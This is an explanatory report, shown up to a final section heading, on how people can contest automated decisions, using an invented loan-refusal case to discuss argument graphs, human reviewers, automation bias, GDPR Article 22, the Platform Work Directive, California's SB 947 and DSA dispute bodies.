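Algocate, which comes out of Henin and Daniel Le Métayer's work on contesting and justifying algorithmic decisions, weighs norms and justifications. A norm is a standard for good decisions that comes from outside the model. If both missed payments were hers, the applicant might cite the norm that a lender should approve people with enough savings to repay. The lender might justify the refusal with the norm that two missed payments are too many at her income. Someone has to decide which norm carries more weight in her case. This approach suits disputes about how to treat a correct record. It helps less when both sides accept the norm but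 disagree about a fact, as they do over the furniture shop's entry.

### An argument graph for the missed payment

Computational argumentation handles both kinds of dispute. It represents a disagreement as claims that attack or support one another, and works out which ones withstand the attacks. Dignum and colleagues propose using it for a dialogue in which the affected person and the organisation take turns adding claims.

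The organisation can begin with a bare assertion, such as "refuse the loan". The applicant can dispute it by asserting the opposite, which works like asking "why?" because the organisation must then give a reason. A stronger reason can defeat that one. In one example, a lender says that someone over 18 can't have a youth loan, and the applicant replies that she is under 25 and unemployed. She wins if the loan's conditions contain an exception for unemployed people under 25.

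The dispute over the missed payment needs six claims:

| Claim | Who relies on it | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| R: Refuse the loan | Lender | The decision under challenge |
| S: Two missed payments give a score of 0.74, which is too low | Lender | Supports R |
| N: The €310 debt isn't hers, so she missed one payment | Applicant | Attacks S and supports O |
| B: The bureau's entry has her name and birth date | Lender | Attacks N |
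| D: The shop's letter gives its customer a different address | Applicant | Attacks B |
| O: One missed payment gives a score of 0.81, which is enough | Applicant | Attacks R |

With an arrow for each attack, the dispute about the debt looks like this:

> D → B → N → S

Nothing attacks D, so D stands and defeats B. B was the only attacker of N, so N also stands and defeats S. That leaves no reason to refuse the loan, and O is a reason to approve it.

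O is necessary because, even if the challenge to the debt succeeds, the corrected score might still be below 0.80, as with the applicant who earned €2,300.

The graph is also drawn on the assumption that the shop's letter defeats the bureau's entry. Dignum and colleagues treat claims that come directly from the system's input, such as B, as the strongest kind, although people can dispute them if the input contains an error. With the same logic, the lender can win by setting rules that rank bureau data above any document from a customer, because B then defeats D, N falls and the refusal stands.

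If the rules rank neither document higher, each attacks the other and the graph may not decide between them. The result then depends on who has to prove their case. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* places that burden on the organisation, which would have to show that the debt is the applicant's. In the dialogue that Dignum and colleagues describe, the side that runs out of strong enough arguments loses. An applicant might therefore lose her challenge to a debt she never had because she couldn't get a letter from the shop.

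Such a system requires the two sides to agree on a formal language for their claims. For software to settle disputes, the organisation also needs a strict list of the arguments and evidence it allows, and Dignum and colleagues note that people might contest that list too. Few organisations have these things. A lender is more likely to have a policy document with phrases such as "satisfactory credit history", and a folder of scanned letters. Language models can now do much of the translation into logic, but if a model mistranslates a claim, the solver will apply correct logic to the wrong claim.

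Dignum and colleagues present their proposal as an idea for future research and do not test it on real disputes. A competent credit officer could resolve the furniture shop's entry in a few minutes without a graph. The method looks more useful for long disputes, or for an organisation that handles thousands of similar disputes and wants its reviewers to treat the same evidence consistently.

### What stops people from contesting

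Many people never get as far as filling in a form to lodge a challenge. Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people seek public services and dispute the results. Near Chennai in India, they held group interviews in three villages with 20 applicants for land deeds, all from the Irula, a historically marginalised tribal community. They also interviewed officials, as well as staff of a charity that helps with applications. In two cities near Boston in the United States, they interviewed six applicants for housing assistance, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority staff.

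Algorithms did not make the decisions in either place, so this is evidence about appeals in general. The obstacles would probably be much the same if algorithms had made the decisions, and some might be worse.

Some people didn't know that anything had happened. One woman near Boston had been following up on her housing application for about a decade when she found that the authority had removed her name. Staff told her, "It's not here. Reapply." The authority sent its letters by certified mail, but people in homeless shelters often don't check their post.

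Contesting also takes time and money. Villagers lost income when they travelled to government offices, and had to pay to copy their documents. Near Boston, people generally had ten days to answer the housing authority. One staff member waited a little longer before sending denials to shelters, and used Google Translate for people she knew did not speak English. This help depended on what she happened to know about the applicant.

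People feared different things. In one village, residents said a local leader had moved them down the list for housing because they had not supported him in an election. Near Boston, immigrants were more worried about seeming ungrateful. A woman from El Salvador appealed successfully with a case manager's help but said she would not do it again: "I don't wanna bother anybody."

That woman also never understood why the authority had turned her down, but her case manager did, and that was enough to win. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the study, calls an explanation necessary but insufficient for contesting a decision. Her case suggests that sometimes only the person helping needs to understand the explanation.

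### What intermediaries do

In India, the charity's coordinators came from Irula communities. The government did not provide a system for acknowledging and escalating applications, so the coordinators in effect created their own. Because officials sometimes claimed that they had never received an application, the coordinators kept dated copies and asked officials to sign them at each follow-up meeting. If an official still didn't respond, the coordinators could file a freedom of information request or hand the papers to the head of the district at a weekly public session. The charity's lawyer could also petition the state's high court.

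Collective action also made it safer to complain. Officials had repeatedly refused a widow's card to a woman whose husband had disappeared, because she had no death certificate. She and others in similar circumstances went to the district office as a group, and the official in charge issued the cards right away.

Near Boston, lawyers mostly helped people present facts they already had. One described tenants who simply apologise at a hearing. The lawyer would instead explain that the tenant was being treated for anxiety and depression, and that a doctor would review the medication to prevent the problem from recurring. Another said agencies are not supposed to require "magic language" such as "reasonable accommodation" (the legal term for adjustments for disabled people), but may not help people who don't use it. A challenge form with a fixed list of legal grounds could easily create the same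 problem.

Case managers caught mistakes by the authority too. One noticed staff demanding information that state rules did not require, which could have led them to refuse an undocumented immigrant. But help was scarce. Most legal organisations in the area focused on people at risk of losing their homes, and fewer helped those whose applications had failed.

To build a case against an algorithm that landlords used to screen tenants, one lawyer worked with housing charities to find people it had rejected and help them dispute the results. This let the team investigate which applications succeeded and whether the landlords and the screening company responded to appeals, and so learn more than any single applicant could have from her own rejection.

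### Tools for social counsellors

If intermediaries do much of the work of challenging decisions, it makes sense to design for them. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors, who help people deal with welfare agencies, to develop an interface for a system that flags possible welfare fraud. They studied what counsellors need to know, turned this into a list of requirements, and then designed and evaluated rough sketches followed by more realistic prototypes.

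The counsellors prioritized information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how a client might feel when reading them. The explanations could help them identify grounds for a challenge and discuss the case with clients. A conversational format let them ask questions flexibly. The study also found that human intervention remained crucial.

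The counsellors wanted to explore predictions, whereas people with low AI literacy in the Delft study mostly did not care how the system worked. A welfare agency could therefore reasonably give the client a short letter and the counsellor a tool for asking "what if" questions. The study of counsellors is good evidence of what they want from such a tool, but it does not establish that their clients would get more wrong decisions reversed.

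### Whether appeals make decisions seem fairer

Karusala and colleagues summarise experiments on how people perceive decisions they can appeal. Yurrita's group found that explanations and appeals both contribute to a sense of fairness, but that explanations did not help people question how the decision process was set up. Lyons and colleagues found that people preferred human review to review by an algorithm because it seemed to offer more chance of a dialogue and of influencing the result.

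These findings give organisations a reason to offer appeals, but perceived fairness is a poor measure of whether an appeal works. People might feel better about a refusal after filling in a friendly form, even if the form never led to a reversal. Applicants could learn more from the share of challenges that change a decision and how long challenges take.

### Reducing the need to challenge

Karusala and colleagues want organisations to take on more of the work. An explanation could list common defences and the kinds of context that have helped other people. The system could ask each applicant whether she wants an advocate to contact her. When a case is close to the threshold, the system could ask for more information before refusing.

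The lender could adopt the last idea by writing to everyone who scores between 0.70 and 0.80 and asking them to confirm the entries that counted against them, much as Huang and Grote propose for the mortgage applicant. But it would have to handle more replies.

People also have to receive the letter. The housing authority near Boston already wrote to applicants with criminal records before refusing them, so that they could explain their circumstances. Few replied, and one staff member wondered whether the letters had arrived. Karusala and colleagues suggest combining written and digital messages, and letting applicants name someone, such as a case manager, for the authority to contact.

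## Human review of a contested decision

In the invented loan case, credit officer Samira Haddad has until 24 March to answer the applicant. She has to find out whether the €310 debt belongs to the applicant and, if it doesn't, score the application again. She can only do this properly if the lender gives her the material she needs and lets her act on what she finds. Otherwise she may do little more than read the computer's result and agree with it.

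### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

The lender should give Haddad the applicant's challenge, the shop's letter, the decision log and the lending rules. She also needs a contact at the credit bureau, because the log shows that the bureau matched the entry without an address but doesn't show whether the bureau has learned more since then.

The order in which she sees these things can affect her judgment. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists who read scans with help from an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, so they became more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Independence still seems worth having in a review, which is supposed to be a second opinion.

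A sensible order for Haddad would be:

1. The applicant's objection and her evidence.
2. The recorded facts and the source of each one, without the score.
3. Haddad's own written finding on whether the debt is the applicant's.
4. The original score, and a new score from the same version of the model using the corrected facts.
5. Anything relevant that the model ignores, such as savings.

The order matters less in this case than in many others, because Haddad can't tell from a score of 0.74 who bought the furniture. If the applicant instead accepted that she had missed both payments and argued that her savings outweighed them, Haddad would have to judge the whole application, and the score could easily sway her.

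### Authority, time and independence

Haddad needs the power to correct the file and approve the loan. If she can only recommend a reversal to the manager who set the threshold, the manager is the real reviewer and should see the shop's letter too.

She also needs enough time. If the lender expects her to close 40 challenges in an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each. If checking a disputed entry with the bureau takes half an hour, she could check at most 16 a day and would have to decide the others from the file that produced the refusal.

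Independence depends partly on who does the review. Under US rules for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use instead of the standard public scheme, the person who decides an appeal must not have been involved in the original denial. If the dispute is about medical need, that person must also be a doctor with suitable expertise. When a machine made the first decision, almost any employee would count as uninvolved, so the reviewer's incentives matter more. If Haddad approves a loan and the borrower defaults, the lender can trace the loss to her, but if she wrongly upholds a refusal, probably nobody will ever find out. A lender could reduce this pressure to refuse by having a colleague check a sample of the refusals she upholds as well as the loans she approves.

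### What the reviewer records and tells the applicant

In a comment on the Colorado rules, which Contestability summarises, Kerry Thornhill asks for records made at the time of what the human decision-maker actually considered. A box marked "reviewed" does not show this. In her note, Haddad could record which documents she opened, whom she called, what she found, which model version she ran and why she reached her decision. She should write it before anyone asks her to defend the result.

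The letter to the applicant can be shorter:

> We have changed our decision and approved your loan of €8,000. The €310 debt to the furniture shop is not yours. The shop's customer lives at a different address, and the credit bureau has confirmed that it matched the debt to you using only your name and birth date. Without the debt, your application scores 0.81, and we lend above 0.80. We have corrected our file and asked the bureau to correct its own. Samira Haddad made this decision and can answer your questions.

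If Haddad had upheld the refusal, she would have needed to say why the shop's letter did not persuade her. A reply saying only "We have reviewed your application and our decision stands" would have left the applicant unable to tell whether anyone had read the letter.

### GDPR Article 22

European law requires human involvement only for some decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as cancelling a contract or refusing an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three situations in which an organisation may make such decisions: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, and when the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

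People have the right to human intervention, to be heard and to contest an automated decision when the organisation relies on a contract or consent. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

A company could try to avoid all this by having an employee approve each result. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their guidelines on Article 22, which require human involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in *Humans in the lead*, a 2026 report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation, LOTI). Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. When someone contests a decision, the reviewer should also assess any new information that person provides.

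The researcher Ben Wagner coined the term "quasi-automation" in 2019 for systems that include people only as a rubber stamp. The guidelines rule this out in principle, but an outsider can hardly tell from a signature how much thought the reviewer gave the decision. To judge that, the applicant would need to see Haddad's notes, how long she spent on the case or her record on other cases.

Human involvement in a decision can remove the right to a review, just as it can remove the duty to explain the decision. If a credit officer had carefully considered the original application, the applicant could not have demanded a review under Article 22. But the officer might still have trusted the false entry, since nobody had told them it was wrong. A careful first decision therefore doesn't replace a review in which the applicant can point out errors.

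### When a score is the decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit bureaus. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The case arose after a lender refused someone a loan based on a score from SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision, but the Court rejected this argument.

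The Court was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The bureau would then owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender might not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The referring German court had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

The Court of Justice did not say what percentage of low-scoring applicants a lender would have to refuse to count as drawing strongly on the score. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 without reading their files clearly does. It's harder to say whether a lender does if it refuses 70 of every 100 after an officer has read each file.

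The ruling can also split the review between two organisations, because only an employee at the bureau can correct the score and only an employee at the lender can grant the loan. An applicant may therefore need to contest both the score and the lender's decision, ideally starting with the bureau so that the lender reconsiders her application with the corrected score.

### The proposed change to Article 22

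Regulators have read Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, so it applies even if nobody complains. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of situations in which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal is part of a wider package on data and privacy, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

National governments resisted the change to Article 22's structure, and their first compromise text dropped it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, explains the next version, which also kept the prohibition. As a concession to business, an accompanying recital would let a company rely on the contract exception without showing that only a machine could have made the decision. The lender could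 therefore automate refusals even though Haddad can assess applications herself, but the applicant could still ask her to review the refusal.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament adopts its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and as of late October it had set no date for a vote (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Until the two sides agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

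### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK has already relaxed its version. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, generally allow organisations to make significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards. A British lender no longer has to show that the applicant agreed to automation or that automation is necessary for a contract.

The official text, *Rights of the data subject*, sets out four safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decisions it has made about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, which organisations can use in these decisions only with explicit consent, or where both a substantial public interest and either a contract or a law justify it.

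Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so the rule against token reviews is now in the legislation. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision results from profiling (using personal data to predict or evaluate things about someone). The rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same definition but cover a decision with a legal effect only if that effect is adverse.

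Someone who only enters data into a system is not meaningfully involved in the decision that follows, according to *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that predates the new articles. So an employee who types in the applicant's income has not reviewed her application.

The new articles set no deadline for a review and no rules on what the reviewer must look at. Ministers can add such details by regulation if Parliament approves. They can also declare whether a particular kind of human involvement, such as a five-second check, counts as meaningful.

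### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) gives more detailed protection to people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The people who oversee the platform's automated systems must have the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

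Suppose a platform suspends a courier because its software flagged his account as possibly shared. Under Article 11, the platform must give him written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and a contact person with whom he can discuss the facts. He or his representative can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

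This is much closer to a working procedure than Article 22 of the GDPR, which sets no deadline for the review and has no provision on the reviewer's job security. However, the Directive does not bar the person who approved the suspension from reviewing it. Two weeks is also a long time for a courier to go without income, and the Directive does not generally require the platform to restore his account while it considers the case.

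### California's SB 947

California's new law on discipline and dismissal puts human review before the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output. They can't use output that the reviewer does not corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

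How much this protects workers depends on what counts as corroboration. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes a duty to conduct "an independent investigation". In the version that passed, the reviewer could use either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026).

Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a worker because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes a day. A reviewer will find the 40 minutes in the scanner log and could claim to have corroborated the output. But the log wouldn't reveal the mistake if the scanner was idle because the conveyor belt kept stopping. The reviewer might learn that by asking the worker's colleagues, though the law may accept either check.

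The worker may also have no chance to mention the conveyor belt in time. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that she receives a notice after the employer has used the system and can then ask for a description of the data about her. In Colorado, by contrast, the affected person can ask for reconsideration after an adverse decision. California's Act sets penalties of up to $500 per violation and doesn't let workers sue, so they will depend on the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce it.

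### Whether reviewers notice errors

All these laws rely on a competent person to notice when a machine's output is wrong. Research on automation gives reasons to doubt that this will happen. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that people monitor automated systems less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. This was true of both experts and beginners, and practice alone did not solve the problem.

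In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

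Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. They could see the scan, so access to the evidence was not enough to prevent these errors.

Newer experiments suggest that people are no better at noticing discrimination. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favoured candidates of one race, participants favoured the same candidates up to about 90% of the time.

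None of these people were reviewing a complaint. Haddad knows that someone disputes a particular entry, and she has a letter that contradicts it, so she has much more reason to be suspicious than a radiologist working through 50 scans. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about routine human approval than about reviews of contested decisions.

More encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a model to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show staff some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff knew what the caller had told them and could look at the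 family's records themselves.

It is hard to draw a firm conclusion from one county, but the finding fits a broader pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person working alone outperformed the AI. A reviewer is most likely to outperform the system when she has information that it lacks, and a challenge from the affected person is an obvious way for her to get it.

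### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. An agency can then defend a faulty system by pointing to the human who checks it. When something goes wrong, that employee gets the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

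The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an employee a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Haddad could easily become one. If she has 12 minutes per case and approves a refusal based on a false entry, the lender can say that a qualified officer reviewed the decision.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it before the system is put into use.

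In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that the people who oversee AI are fallible, and proposes governing them by principles similar to those democracies apply to officials. Citizens don't simply trust officials to behave well; institutions limit officials' powers, make them give reasons and let others challenge them.

Green's criticism seems strongest for systems that routinely need a person to catch their errors. It is weaker for a review that starts with a complaint, since the affected person helps find the error. But such a review does nothing for people who never complain, so it doesn't excuse a system that makes frequent mistakes. Green's proposal also offers little to someone who has already been refused a loan by an existing system, because she needs a competent reviewer now, whether or not the lender should have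 bought the system.

### What people want from a review

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people what kind of review they would choose. They used a conjoint experiment, in which participants repeatedly choose between options that differ in several ways at once. A participant might choose between a quick review by an algorithm and a slower one by a human. Researchers can estimate from many such choices how much each feature matters.

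The reviews differed in who conducted them, whether the affected person could take part and how long they took. People wanted a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a prompt result. In a separate survey, respondents rated human review with participation as the fairest. They also valued dignity and having someone fully understand their situation.

These hypothetical choices, like ratings of fairness, don't show which process corrects the most errors. Letting the applicant take part, which people prefer, probably also improves accuracy, because the applicant can then produce the shop's letter. But the preference for a prompt result may conflict with accuracy, since a lender could speed up reviews by giving Haddad less time per case, which would make her more likely to repeat the model's mistake.

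### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Some of the best figures on the outcomes of appeals come from health insurance in the United States. Medicare Advantage insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing treatment. According to the health policy organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

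That means roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. About 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

The share of unchallenged denials that were wrong may be lower than four in five, because doctors and patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some appeals also succeed because they include documents that were missing from the first request, in which case the insurer's original decision may have been reasonable.

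The US health department's inspector general took a random sample of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Its 2022 report found that 13% of the denied requests for approval met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 81%, but the same rate in 2024 would still mean more than 500,000 wrongful denials. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the data come from different years and the two measures differ.

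We can also learn little about AI in particular from these figures. Insurers use algorithms in some of these decisions, but KFF's totals do not separate those denials from ones that staff made without algorithms. The figures do show that reviewers reverse many decisions when people appeal, and that most people who receive a denial never appeal.

### How to tell a review from a signature

An applicant, adviser or auditor can use four questions to judge whether a human review is real.

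**Can the reviewer consider new evidence?** Haddad should be able to read the shop's letter and call the bureau, not just reread the data the model used.

**Can the reviewer reverse the decision?** The lender should be able to show a document that gives the reviewer this power, and cases in which she has used it. If she needs permission every time she reverses a refusal but never when she upholds one, she has a strong incentive to uphold them.

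**Is the reversal rate plausible?** The right rate depends on how many challenges are justified. If one in ten is, a careful reviewer would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding nothing to reverse in 50 cases (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). After ten cases the chance would be 35%, so an auditor can conclude little from a short record. A very high rate may mean that the reviewer is correctly reversing many bad decisions, which is a reason to examine the system that made them.

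The lender can also test its reviewers directly by mixing in invented cases with known errors. If Haddad's team catches 18 of 20 false entries, that is better evidence than any reversal rate. The invented cases would have to look ordinary, because people are likely to take more care when they know someone is testing them.

The reviewer should give written reasons that respond to the applicant's own argument and evidence. If the lender could send the same letter to everyone it turns down, the applicant can't tell from it whether anyone considered what she submitted.

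## Complaints to dispute bodies, regulators and courts

If Samira Haddad upholds the refusal, the loan applicant has to take her case outside the lender. Where she should go depends on what she wants, which might be the loan, a corrected credit file, an explanation, or compensation. She might also want the bureau to stop matching debts by name and birth date alone. No single body is likely to give her all of this. A data protection authority can order the bureau to correct its file but can't award compensation. Courts can, but they would rarely order a bank to lend. A fine would go to the state rather than to her, though it may deter other lenders.

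| Route in the EU | What it can do | Time | Cost to the complainant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online platform's internal complaint | Reverse the platform's decision | No fixed limit | Free |
| Certified dispute body for online platforms | Recommend a reversal | 90 days; up to 180 for complex disputes | Free or a nominal fee |
| Data protection authority | Order access, correction or an end to unlawful processing; impose a fine | News of progress within three months; no general deadline for a result | Free |
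| Market surveillance authority | Order a company to fix or withdraw an AI system | No deadline | Free |
| Court | Award compensation, order disclosure, stop a practice | Often years | Fees and lawyers, and often the other side's costs after a loss |

In the UK, a borrower whose lender has rejected a complaint, or has not answered it within eight weeks, can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The service's final decision binds the lender if the borrower accepts it. EU law requires member states to offer out-of-court dispute resolution for consumer credit but lets them decide much of how it works.

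### The Digital Services Act ladder

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, sets out the steps of a dispute in far more detail than the GDPR does. It covers decisions to remove posts, suspend accounts or leave up content that someone has reported. Platforms make many of these decisions with software.

Suppose a video app suspends the account of a baker in Ghent because its software mistook her cake giveaway for a scam. She gets most of her orders through the app. She has four steps available:

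1. The platform must send her a statement of reasons. It has to give the facts it relied on, the rule it says she broke, whether it used automated means, and how she can challenge the decision.
2. She can complain to the platform for free for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, so the platform may not reject hers by machine alone.
3. She can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays the body's fees, and she normally doesn't have to reimburse them if she loses.
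4. She can sue. She doesn't have to complete the other steps first.

The smallest companies are exempt from the second and third steps.

A complaint form can technically comply with these rules and still be of little use. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let people add explanations or evidence to their appeals. With such a form, the baker could say that she disagreed but couldn't submit proof that she had delivered the prize. Fines for breaches of the DSA can reach 6% of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

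### How often users win

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal processes in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. That leaves about 115 million unsuccessful appeals.

Very few unsuccessful appeals go on to an out-of-court body. According to Agence Europe, these bodies examined just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Numbers have grown quickly since. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes at that body alone between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them eligible. Even 100,000 disputes across all certified bodies would be fewer than one for every thousand unsuccessful appeals.

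The Appeals Centre, which is based in Dublin, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. This average combines very different disputes:

| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Share against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Reported content that the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The user's own content, which the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
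| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Much of the top row comes from campaign groups that report hate speech in bulk. The baker's chances are closer to those in the bottom row, and she is unlikely to get a review. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. It asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms rarely send it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

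If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. It issued 7,378 of these, 72% of all its decisions. Counting them as wins would give users a success rate of 88%, but nobody examined whether the platform was right in these cases. The baker could wait 65 days, the average, for a decision in her favour and still have no account.

Platforms have some excuse. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, explains that some platforms struggle to trace their own moderation decisions from start to finish, and that complicated procedures for connecting with dispute bodies have caused delays. Cooperation can also improve. In October 2025 the Appeals Centre said it had received no help from YouTube, according to AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since signed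 a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first cases. But a platform that can't find the post behind a suspension is unlikely to have given the user a good explanation or reviewed her internal complaint properly.

### Whether platforms follow the decisions

The dispute bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms, which only have to engage with the process in good faith. Results therefore depend heavily on the platform.

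User Rights, a certified dispute body in Berlin, asks platforms what they did after each case. Eder and Russo work there, and Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled content in line with the body's view in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they asked for in 69% of cases involving TikTok, 53% involving LinkedIn and below 7% involving Meta. User Rights has an interest in showing that dispute bodies are valuable, but the low figures for Meta do not make its own service look effective.

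The Appeals Centre has had similar trouble. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three groups that monitor hate speech, but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

Filing a dispute can help even without a ruling. User Rights first gives the platform a chance to reconsider, and 35.8% of its completed cases ended with the platform changing its decision. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

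Platforms face some indirect pressure to comply with dispute bodies' decisions. They must publish the share they implement, and the DSA lists following these decisions as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create. The Commission has ordered a study of the system, including data-sharing, costs and whether decisions can be enforced across borders (Tar (2026), in *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement*).

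Making the decisions binding would help users who win after a real review. It would be harder to justify for default decisions, because platforms would have to restore some scammers' accounts. A better first step might be to fine platforms that repeatedly fail to send the content.

For now, a user whose platform ignores a decision can go to court. A reasoned decision could help her there because it shows that an independent reviewer examined the post and found no violation, while a default decision would show only that the platform didn't reply.

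### Complaints to data protection authorities

The loan applicant can't use the DSA, because a lender's refusal isn't a content decision. Under Article 77 of the GDPR, she can complain to the data protection authority where she lives or works, or where the breach took place. This costs her nothing, and under Article 80 she can ask a suitable non-profit organisation to complain for her.

The authority can order the lender to answer her request for data, the bureau to correct her file, or either company to stop breaking the law. It can't decide that she is creditworthy, but if the lender's refusal was fully automated, the authority can require the human review that Article 22 guarantees.

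The authority must tell her about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months, and she can sue it if it doesn't. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint, so a judge can check whether the authority got the facts and law right. But in 2024 the court held that an authority that finds a breach does not always have to impose a fine or take other corrective action.

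Fines are rare. Between 2018 and 2023, the Dutch authority imposed them in 0.03% of cases, according to PPC Land, a news site that covers advertising and privacy. The site also reports research by the authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. People who don't know about this right are unlikely to complain when an organisation ignores it.

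Cross-border complaints take longest because the authority that receives them usually passes them to the authority in the country where the company has its European headquarters. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will set a deadline of about 15 months for many of these investigations, with extensions for complex ones.

Authorities can also investigate without waiting for a complaint. European data protection authorities plan a joint action on automated recruitment for 2027. In earlier joint actions, they asked many organisations similar questions and pooled the answers. This approach could suit recruitment well, since rejected candidates rarely know how software handled their applications.

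### Article 85 of the AI Act

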